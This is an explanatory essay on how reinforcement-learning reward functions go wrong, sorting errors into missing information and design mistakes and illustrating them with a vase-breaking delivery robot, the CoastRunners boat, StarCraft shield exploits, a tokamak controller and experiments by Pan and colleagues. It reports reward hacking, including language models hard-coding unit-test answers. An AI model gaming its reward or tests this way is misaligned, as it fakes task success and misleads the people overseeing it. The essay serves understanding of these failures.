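# Two ways designers get reward functions wrong: missing information and design mistakes

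## What a reward function is and two ways to get it wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns a higher total. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs and walking robots, and companies now use it in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function, and the person or team who writes it is the designer.

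Designers often get reward functions wrong, so that the program scores very well while doing something nobody wanted. This can happen because the designer didn't know some fact about the goal, or about the situations the program would meet, and couldn't have written the right rule without it. A designer who has all the facts can also make a mistake in turning them into numbers. The resulting behaviour may look identical, but the remedies differ, because checking the code won't supply a fact that nobody had, and further research into the goal won't correct a misplaced minus sign.

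### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and yields a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. For a robot that delivers parcels inside a building, the state is its position on the floor plan and the actions are moves to a neighbouring square. Its designer gives it 10 for reaching the destination and subtracts 1 for every step to discourage delay. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, part of the robot's policy might be to turn left at the stairwell.

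The quantity that training tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from the present onward. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ at 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that have no natural end. A delivery does end, so γ = 1 will do for the robot. Suppose two routes lead to the destination, one of 4 steps and one of 6. The short route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the long route returns 10 − 6 = 4. (At γ = 0.9 the figures are about 3.85 and 1.22, and the short route still wins.)

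Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, meaning the average over whatever chance events the environment contains. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, shows how little goes into that search. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each a guess at the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step it nudges one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

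Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and α sets the size of the update. The agent then mostly takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Of these quantities, only r carries information about what the designer wants. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, that the reward is the only task-specific signal and so determines what the agent learns. The agent learns its policy without access to the designer's reasons for choosing the numbers or to anything that seemed too obvious to write down.

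### The objective, the reward and the measure of success

The intended objective is what the designer, or whoever the designer works for, wants the agent to do, which here is to deliver parcels promptly to the right door and leave the building as it was. The written reward is 10 for arrival and −1 per step. Researchers often call the written reward a proxy reward because it stands in for the objective. A task metric is a separate measure that the designer uses to judge the trained agent but not to train it, such as the share of parcels that arrive within five minutes.

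These can differ because one party has the objective and another does the learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the usual engineering setting as one where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent receives only a signal. The designer may also observe more than the agent does.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the choice of a reward a precise form. Fix a learning agent, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions and a fitness function F, which scores how well the agent did over its lifetime. Train the agent under each candidate. The best reward is the one whose trained agent scores highest on F, on average across the environments. For a single environment, this reads

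R* = argmax F(π_R)

where π_R is the policy that training produces from the reward R, and "argmax" picks out the R that makes F largest. Researchers now call this the reward design problem. Its first version concerned animals, with evolution in the designer's seat and reproductive success as F. For an engineered agent, F is the designer's own measure of success.

The formula does not require the best reward to resemble F, and in experiments by Singh and colleagues it did not. In one experiment, a simulated creature lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many that included a small penalty for thirst did better than any based on hunger alone. The best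 penalty was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Other reward functions gave so much reward for relieving thirst that the creature kept drinking and did not eat often enough. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later concluded in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the link between rewarded behaviour and success varies along a continuum from more to less direct.

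So designers can deliberately make the reward differ from the measure of success to help a learner with limited abilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considered the case in which the designer's abilities are limited, and the proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes when they design rewards.

The measure of success can be wrong too. A metric that counts only on-time parcels will miss damaged ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example with simulated humanoid robots. Language models wrote the rewards, and the researchers judged the trained policies by a benchmark's own scoring rule. Of the 67 learned policies, 9 scored above 75%, and human raters found the movement of all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. But the researchers also scripted two policies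 by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned comparable scores on tasks that were supposed to require walking or crawling. A good score on a separate metric is better evidence than a good score on the training reward, but it can still be misleading if the metric is flawed.

### One broken vase, two errors

If a vase stands on the delivery robot's short route, the robot will knock it over by going that way, but it will break nothing on the long route. The building's owner would count a broken vase as a loss of 8, so the short route is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to the owner, and the robot ought to take the long one. Whether it does depends on the value the written reward function assigns to a broken vase.

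| Written reward for a broken vase | Short route | Long route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8, as the owner would want | −2 | 4 | long route |
| 0, because the designer did not know of any vases | 6 | 4 | short route |
| +8, because the designer typed the wrong sign | 14 | 4 | short route |
| −1, because the designer thought that would be enough | 5 | 4 | short route |

In the second row, the designer worked from a floor plan that showed walls and doors but not vases. The reward was correct for the building on that plan, because the short route is better when there are no vases. The error came from the designer's missing information, so rereading the reward function would not have exposed it.

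The designer in the third row knew about the vases and what they were worth, but typed +8 instead of −8. The fourth row shows a subtler design mistake. The code does what its designer intended, but the designer misjudged the effect. A penalty of 1 is smaller than the 2 points the robot saves by taking the short route, so it doesn't change the robot's behavior. Any penalty above 2 would have worked.

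All three faulty rewards lead the robot to break the vase, but the robots would not behave alike if the vase were moved two squares off the short route. A robot whose reward ignores vases would walk past it. A robot whose reward has the wrong sign would take 4 extra steps to smash it, because that raises its return from 6 to 10. Missing information tends to leave an agent indifferent to something that matters, while a flipped sign makes it try to cause damage.

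Even so, inspecting the behaviour or the code doesn't always reveal the cause, which can depend on what the designer knew. A reward with no term for vases might come from a designer who didn't know about them or from one who knew but forgot to add the term. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) call a reward misspecified when an optimal policy for it fails to meet the user's expectations. They trace such failures to wrong beliefs and to limited reasoning about what a reward will produce. Their formal account doesn't cover transcription slips, such as the typed +8.

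An agent can also misbehave when its reward function is good. It acts on learned estimates of value, which can diverge from the reward in situations unlike those it was trained in. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and the online guide *Reward Function Design* distinguishes it from cases where the reward itself is wrong.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the written reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use their title phrase for much the same thing, and they had collected around 60 examples by then. Agents sometimes tamper with the machinery that scores them, but they can also hack a reward without tampering. The delivery robot that breaks the vase has simply found the best policy for the reward it received. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the specification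 of the task and consider the learning algorithm to be working as it should.

Designers rely on proxies because the real objective is rarely available as a number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define simply. For language models, the term "reward hacking" now covers several behaviors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting whatever the reward doesn't measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of a model that passes a set of unit tests (small programs that check other programs) by hard-coding the expected answers, and so earns its reward without writing code that works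 in general.

In principle, nearly every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) recounts a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy escapes this only if one of the two reward functions is constant (leaving aside proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does). A hackable reward can still lead to good behaviour, provided that training gets all the way to the best policy. Suppose the robot's designer sets the vase penalty at 3 when it should be 8. The short route then returns 3 and the long route 4, so the best policy under the proxy is the right one. The proxy is still hackable. A robot that stands still earns 0, and a half-trained robot that has found only the short route gains 3 points over standing still while leaving the owner 2 points worse off.

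More often, the danger is that better training makes matters worse. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate exploit and settle near the intended solution, while a strong one finds the exploit, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking during tool use on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. This fits the observation, but it compares only one pair of models under one test protocol, so it is suggestive at most.

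### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known real case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the OpenAI team trained its agent on those points.

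The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

The designers knew their informal goal, which was finishing the race. They used the game's score as the reward instead of writing their own, because they assumed the score would reflect that goal. On the same assumption, they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. They didn't know that, in this environment, the layout of the targets allowed a high score without finishing the race. So far this looks like missing information, much like the floor plan without vases.

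But it could also be called a design mistake. The game rewards targets rather than progress, so anyone who asked which policy would score highest would have reason to suspect a problem before seeing the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues read the case this way, treating the targets as a badly designed reward for intermediate progress that changed the best policy from racing to circling. Which label fits better depends on how well the team understood the scoring before training began, and Clark and Amodei do not say. The missing fact was easy to find, since a single look at the trained boat revealed it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have been enough to stop the circling.

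## Where in the design process the error enters

The designer of a reward function starts with an idea of what the agent should do. The designer then uses beliefs about the environment and what the agent can do in it to predict how the agent would behave under different rewards, and writes down a reward whose predicted behaviour looks right. An error can enter at any of these steps. Mechergui and Sreedharan built a framework called Expectation Alignment to distinguish these sources of error. They had already argued in *Goal Alignment* (2024) that other researchers were overlooking the mismatch between the behaviour people expect of an agent and the behaviour their stated objective produces.

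### Expectations, beliefs and predictions

Expectation Alignment uses two descriptions of the same task, neither of which includes a reward. The robot's domain, D_R, lists the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the discount factor and the starting state. The human's domain, D_H, lists what the designer believes these to be.

The designer's expectations are limits on how often the agent should be in certain states. Mechergui and Sreedharan express them through the occupancy frequency x(s), a discounted measure of how often a policy visits state s. "Never enter s" becomes x(s) = 0, and "reach s" becomes x(s) > 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people have such lists in mind. Designers also couldn't simply provide the list instead of a reward, because it might be very long and they would tend to leave out states they believed impossible,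 such as the robot jumping onto a table.

The remaining piece is the planning function, P_H. For a given domain and reward, it returns the policies that the designer thinks the agent might adopt. Two definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the designer predicts for it, using D_H, meets all of the designer's expectations in D_H.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in D_R fails at least one of those expectations.

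The errors in the rewards that led the delivery robot to break a vase enter at different points in this scheme. The designer who worked from a floor plan without vases had a wrong D_H. The designer who set the penalty at 1 had an accurate D_H but a bad planning function, and so predicted the long route when the optimal policy was the short one. A penalty of exactly 2 would also count as misspecified, because it makes both routes worth 4 and a reward is misspecified if even one optimal policy breaks the vase.

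The mistyped +8 falls outside the scheme because the reward was not human-sufficient. Anyone who reread that line would predict a smashed vase. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude such slips and cite earlier work showing that misspecified rewards are common even without them.

The scheme also takes the designer's expectations as given. If the designer misunderstood what the building's owner wanted, the reward could meet every expectation on the list and still be wrong.

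### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate a false belief with an agent that can press one of two switches, A or B. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer believes that A leads to the safe state, but B does.

The framework assigns a reward to each pair of state and action. The agent acts only once, so the reward function is just two numbers, r_A for pressing A and r_B for pressing B. The designer will accept a reward function only if it makes A the better choice, which requires r_A > r_B. But the agent is guaranteed to reach safety only if r_B > r_A, so no reward function can meet both conditions. Setting the two numbers equal doesn't help, because both presses are then optimal and pressing A ends in the unsafe state.

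This proves the general theorem that for some tasks, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The theorem holds even if the designer predicts only policies that are optimal in D_H, so flawless reasoning does not prevent misspecification. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense in such cases to speak of one true reward, since the designer would reject any reward that worked. The expectation that the agent should end up safe does carry over from one model to the other, so their method has the agent ask the user which states to reach or avoid.

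The proof depends on attaching rewards to actions rather than states. If the designer could reward the agent for reaching the safe state instead of for pressing a switch, the same reward would be right in both models, and the mistaken belief about the wiring would do no harm. Mechergui and Sreedharan do attach rewards to states in their experiments. So the example partly shows the risk of rewarding an action when the designer cares about its outcome.

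In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a related theorem that allows rewards to depend on the state reached. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of behaviours. They proved that for some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits them all. They take this to mean that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will operate in, since uncertainty about it may rule out a correct reward.

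### A working test

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) describes misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. It notes that a reward function might contain bugs or lack important details that never occurred to the designer. One way to tell missing information from design mistakes is to imagine a second designer who knows exactly what the real one knew but reasons and codes without error. If the second designer's reward function would still be wrong, the real designer lacked information; if it would be right, the real designer made a mistake. This is a working test rather than an established definition, and some cases are hard to classify with it.

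The case of the two switches is fairly easy to classify. The faultless designer shares the false belief, so they also reward A and fail, which means the cause is missing information. False beliefs count as missing information because the remedy is the same in both cases, which is to find out how the switches are wired.

The error is harder to locate when the designer knew a fact but didn't work out its consequences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's hit points or shields. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that regenerate. Agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. This is a design mistake because the designers very likely knew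 about regenerating shields, an ordinary feature of the game, and a faultless designer would have foreseen the cycle.

The test also depends on whose knowledge counts as the designer's. Dharna and colleagues recount how Martin Riedmiller's team trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The agent kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The plasma physicists on the project knew that nobody should use the coils that way, and they asked the team not to do it again. If "the designer" means the machine-learning researchers, they may well have lacked this knowledge. If it means the whole collaboration, the physicists had the knowledge and somebody failed to include it in the task specification. Either way, the physicists' knowledge had to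 reach whoever specified the task.

Sometimes designers know that a fact is missing and decide not to look for it. Suppose the vase on the short route is probably a cheap one, whose loss counts as 1 to the owner, but has a one-in-ten chance of being the valuable one, whose loss counts as 8. The designer could call the owner to ask. Without the call, the best available penalty is the average loss, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, and the robot takes the short route for an expected value of 6 − 1.7 = 4.3. With the call, the robot takes the short route if the vase is cheap (worth 5) and the long route if it is valuable (worth 4), which averages 4.9. The call is therefore worth making only if it subtracts less than 0.6 on the same scale.

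A designer who skips an expensive call has reasoned correctly but will still get the reward wrong one time in ten. Skipping a nearly free call is a lapse of judgement, but the resulting error also counts as missing information under the test, because rechecking the reward could not have revealed which vase it was.

### Goals that no reward can express

The test would misclassify one kind of failure. Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that some goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

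A small example shows why a reward function sometimes can't single out the policies a designer wants. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. If a reward makes both policies optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state, because the policies choose different actions there. An agent that takes the same action in both states then does just as well, even though the designer wanted to rule that out.

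In this case, a designer with every relevant fact and perfect reasoning would still fail, so the cause is neither missing information nor a design mistake. The test therefore also needs to establish whether any further fact would have helped. If not, the problem is the form of the reward.

One remedy is to put more into the state. If the state also records the direction of the agent's first move, the designer can reward later moves that match it. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention the same device for tasks that require visiting places in order. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists other options, including several objectives at once, temporal logic (formulas about the order of events) and rewards that depend on history. It also warns that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not imply that a Markov reward can capture every reasonable preference. The theorem shows that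 consistent preferences over gambles amount to maximising an expected number. A designer who could have enlarged the state but didn't think of it has arguably made a mistake after all.

Nobody knows how often this limit matters in practice. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some sets had no Markov reward. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the share of real tasks with no Markov reward could be quite different. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finite environments that the designer fully knows, which either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

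### Telling the causes apart after the agent misbehaves

Goal misgeneralization, where the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal, can look just like a faulty reward from the outside. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Someone who saw only the test runs might well conclude that the designer had rewarded moving right.

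An agent's total reward shows whether a faulty reward function caused its behaviour. An agent that hacks a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agents scored poorly on the reward that had trained them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an even starker case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that always did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected more and more negative reward, although it could observe that reward directly. Standing still or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

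Shah and colleagues distinguish this failure of goal from a failure of capability. In their example of the latter, they flipped the same agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Changing the training conditions is another way to find out. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes on a grid where an agent earned 1 for each apple, lost 1 for each collision with a monster, and earned nothing for picking up shields, which protected it. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, but one trained on episodes of 100 steps did not. The reward function stayed the same in both experiments, so it can't have caused the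 difference in behavior.

A more direct approach is to examine the reward function without looking at the trained agent. Muslimani et al. (2024), in *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, propose a coefficient that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. In the delivery robot example, the building's owner values the long route at 4, standing still at 0 and the short route, where the robot breaks a vase, at −2. The reward function that ignores vases gives them 4, 0 and 6. The two rankings match on only one of the three pairs, placing the long route above standing still, so the reward function is at fault however the robot was trained.

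That does not show whether the designer lacked a fact or made a mistake. The Expectation Alignment definitions suggest checking whether the best policy for the written reward, computed in the designer's own model of the task, does what the designer expects. The reward that ignores vases passes this check on its designer's floor plan, which suggests missing information. The penalty of 1 and the typed +8 fail even on a plan that shows the vase, so they look like mistakes.

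| What to check | Missing information | Design mistake | Faulty learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the written reward while the agent misbehaves | high | high | low |
| Best policy for that reward in the designer's own model | as the designer intended | not as intended | as the designer intended |
| The reward's ranking of real behaviours | differs from the user's | differs from the user's | matches the user's |

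Real cases are rarely this easy to classify. The checks assume that someone can still compute the reward where the agent misbehaves, and that the designer's model has been recorded somewhere. The causes can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalize badly from it. Failures in language models are even harder to classify. Shah and colleagues include InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, among their examples of misgeneralization, on the grounds that it learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats as conjecture the claim that such answers come from misgeneralization rather than a misspecified reward.

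### Two earlier ways of dividing the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts failures by where in the design process they arise, using an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase to clean faster, or disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to consult often. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask people about every object. Or the objective may be right but the error may lie in the learning, as when a robot trained in offices moves to a factory floor.

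This division separates bad rewards from bad learning, but it groups missing information and design mistakes together under "wrong objective". The vase could be an example of either. Amodei and colleagues observe that a designer who worries about the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, and that the real difficulty is the many similar things nobody has listed. The case of the expensive objective resembles the phone call about the vase, because the information exists but the designer can get only some of it.

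Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, took their division from economics. A complete contract would specify what one party owes the other for every action in every state of the world, and economists have long held that people can't routinely write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Drafters fail to think of some contingencies, others cost too much to investigate or describe, and some facts can't be verified by a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more.

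Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these. Designers overlook side effects, save engineering effort, run into learning problems that no known method solves, and release rewards they plan to revise. They call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They consider plain drafting errors less interesting, so most of their list concerns missing information or technical limits. Bounded rationality, the economists' term for people's limited powers of thought, includes both missing information and design mistakes, since a designer may never think of a contingency or may fail to work out the effect of an incentive.

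They stress that the parallel has a limit. Law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, so a courier's contract doesn't need a clause telling the courier not to break the vases, but the robot has only its reward function to go on.

### Whether sorting the errors is worth the trouble

Dharna and colleagues expect that approximations of safety or alignment "will almost certainly be vulnerable to reward hacking", and they doubt that retraining against each newly discovered exploit can prevent unforeseen ones. After the StarCraft researchers fixed the shield exploit, their agents broke the simulator itself. If nearly every reward has loopholes, it may seem pointless to ask how each one got there, though Dharna and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

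There is good reason not to expect a finished, loophole-free reward. But the researchers in these cases still had to choose a repair, and the right one depended on the cause. Riedmiller's team took away the agent's auxiliary coils and retrained it. In another project, people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the object and the camera. The judges couldn't tell how far away things were, so the researchers added visual cues to help them estimate depth. Dharna and colleagues group exploits by remedy. A designer generally has to revise flawed scoring, but usually has to fix bugs or add constraints when the environment permits something it shouldn't. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together.

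A repair aimed at the wrong cause can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans using a learned world model and a biased reward model. Improving the world model would normally help the agent handle new situations, but here it could make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, more varied training levels helped the CoinRun agents because their reward was correct, but the same treatment would only make the delivery robot with the +8 reward better at finding vases to break.

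## When the designer lacks information about the goal

The delivery robot's designer lacked a single fact and could have learned it by walking through the building. Other gaps in information are harder to fill. Sometimes nobody has imagined the situation that causes trouble. Sometimes the designer knows what matters but can't measure it, or works for people who want different things.

### Kinds of missing information

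A reward function returns a number for every state the agent reaches, including states its designer never considered. If the designer planned for grass and dirt and the robot meets lava, a reward function with no term for lava doesn't penalize the robot for crossing it. Dharna and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which the playground at first had no edges. The hiders had a head start, so they picked up a section of wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it. They had built the playground themselves, so a flawless reasoner might have predicted the escape, and the case therefore falls between missing information and a design mistake.

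Designers also leave out things they would recognise immediately if someone mentioned them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room.

Designers know about some outcomes that are difficult to measure, such as how hard a care robot presses on a patient when it has no contact force sensor. Strongly rewarding something measurable can then draw effort away from these outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. These teachers would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer who can measure a self-driving car's speed much better than its courtesy may get better results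 by weakening the reward for speed.

In other cases the goal is clear, but an agent reaches it too rarely to learn from it, so the designer rewards a poor substitute. Winning the dungeon game NetHack is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Designers commonly use the game's score instead, which increases with monsters killed and gold collected. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters instead of going deeper.

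A designer may also know which terms belong in the reward function but not how much of one is worth giving up for another. This doesn't always matter. The delivery robot should take the long route whenever the vase is worth more than 2, so a designer who knows only that its value lies between 3 and 20 can pick any penalty in that range. But a designer who knows only that the value lies between 1 and 3 can't tell which route is right.

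Finally, the people affected may disagree. Suppose the building's tenants, who want their parcels quickly, count the broken vase as a loss of only 1. The short route is then worth 5 to them and the long route 4, while the owner values the same routes at −2 and 4. Whatever penalty the designer chooses, the robot will take one route or the other, so either the owner or the tenants will get the route they value less. Asking more people would reveal this disagreement but not settle it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result in economics showing that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own utility. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) write that choosing a reward often amounts to making a public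 policy decision.

### Why the agent uses up what the reward omits

An agent may damage things its reward doesn't mention. The delivery robot is indifferent to vases, so it spares only those that are out of its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what this indifference leads to when everything people value draws on the same limited resources.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100 in the model. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

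Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below 0. If it keeps the members of each pair equal, training takes it through these states:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
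| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Between the last two rows, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 points in total, to gain 0.14 points of reward. A designer who valued all four equally would reject that exchange, but the reward function doesn't count the lost diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this holds generally in their model. If the agent's improvements settle at a final state, every quantity the reward function omits is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the agent could reduce an omitted quantity slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

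A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each further unit of a good thing is worth less relative to what must be given up for it. Then optimising any incomplete reward eventually drives the true value below any given level, provided that some quantity the reward leaves out can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that the agent optimises without end, whereas real training stops. It also assumes that everything competes for the same resources, so it doesn't apply to the vase off the robot's route.

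The true value in the table rises before it falls, so early results would reassure the designers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, high reward goes with genuine quality, but this correlation breaks down once the model's outputs move away from the kind the reward was built to judge.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks

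Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe an early systematic experiment on trained agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a true reward not used in training.

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers on a highway. In the COVID task, the agent tightens or loosens social-distancing rules for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. A third agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

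Pan and colleagues sorted the faulty rewards into three classes. In a misweighting, the reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, it uses a different measure to capture the same concept. In a scope error, it measures over too small an area or too short a time. The researchers then increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

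| Task | Fault in the written reward | Class | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
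| COVID | penalises harm to health too little | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | includes a penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | uses health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. In the clearest example, cars joined a highway from a ramp, and the reward was average speed while the true goal was a short commute. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck and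 made the average commute longer. A designer extrapolating from the results for smaller networks would have had no warning of this change.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three ways other than model size. When they let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, the written reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing gave the COVID agent a better view of the epidemic but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, when the reward gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

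Most of the faulty rewards had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even for agents that had finished training, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have approved them. However, the researchers chose the nine faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

These classes describe how a written reward differs from the true one, not what its designer knew. A scope error comes closest to pure missing information. If a city can afford to monitor only its highways, even a flawless designer has no data on the side streets, though they would suspect that congestion might move there. Misweighting could come from either missing information or a design mistake. A designer who was never told how much people dislike lane changes lacks information, while one who knew but guessed that a small penalty would suffice made the same mistake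 as the designer who assigned the vase a value of 1.

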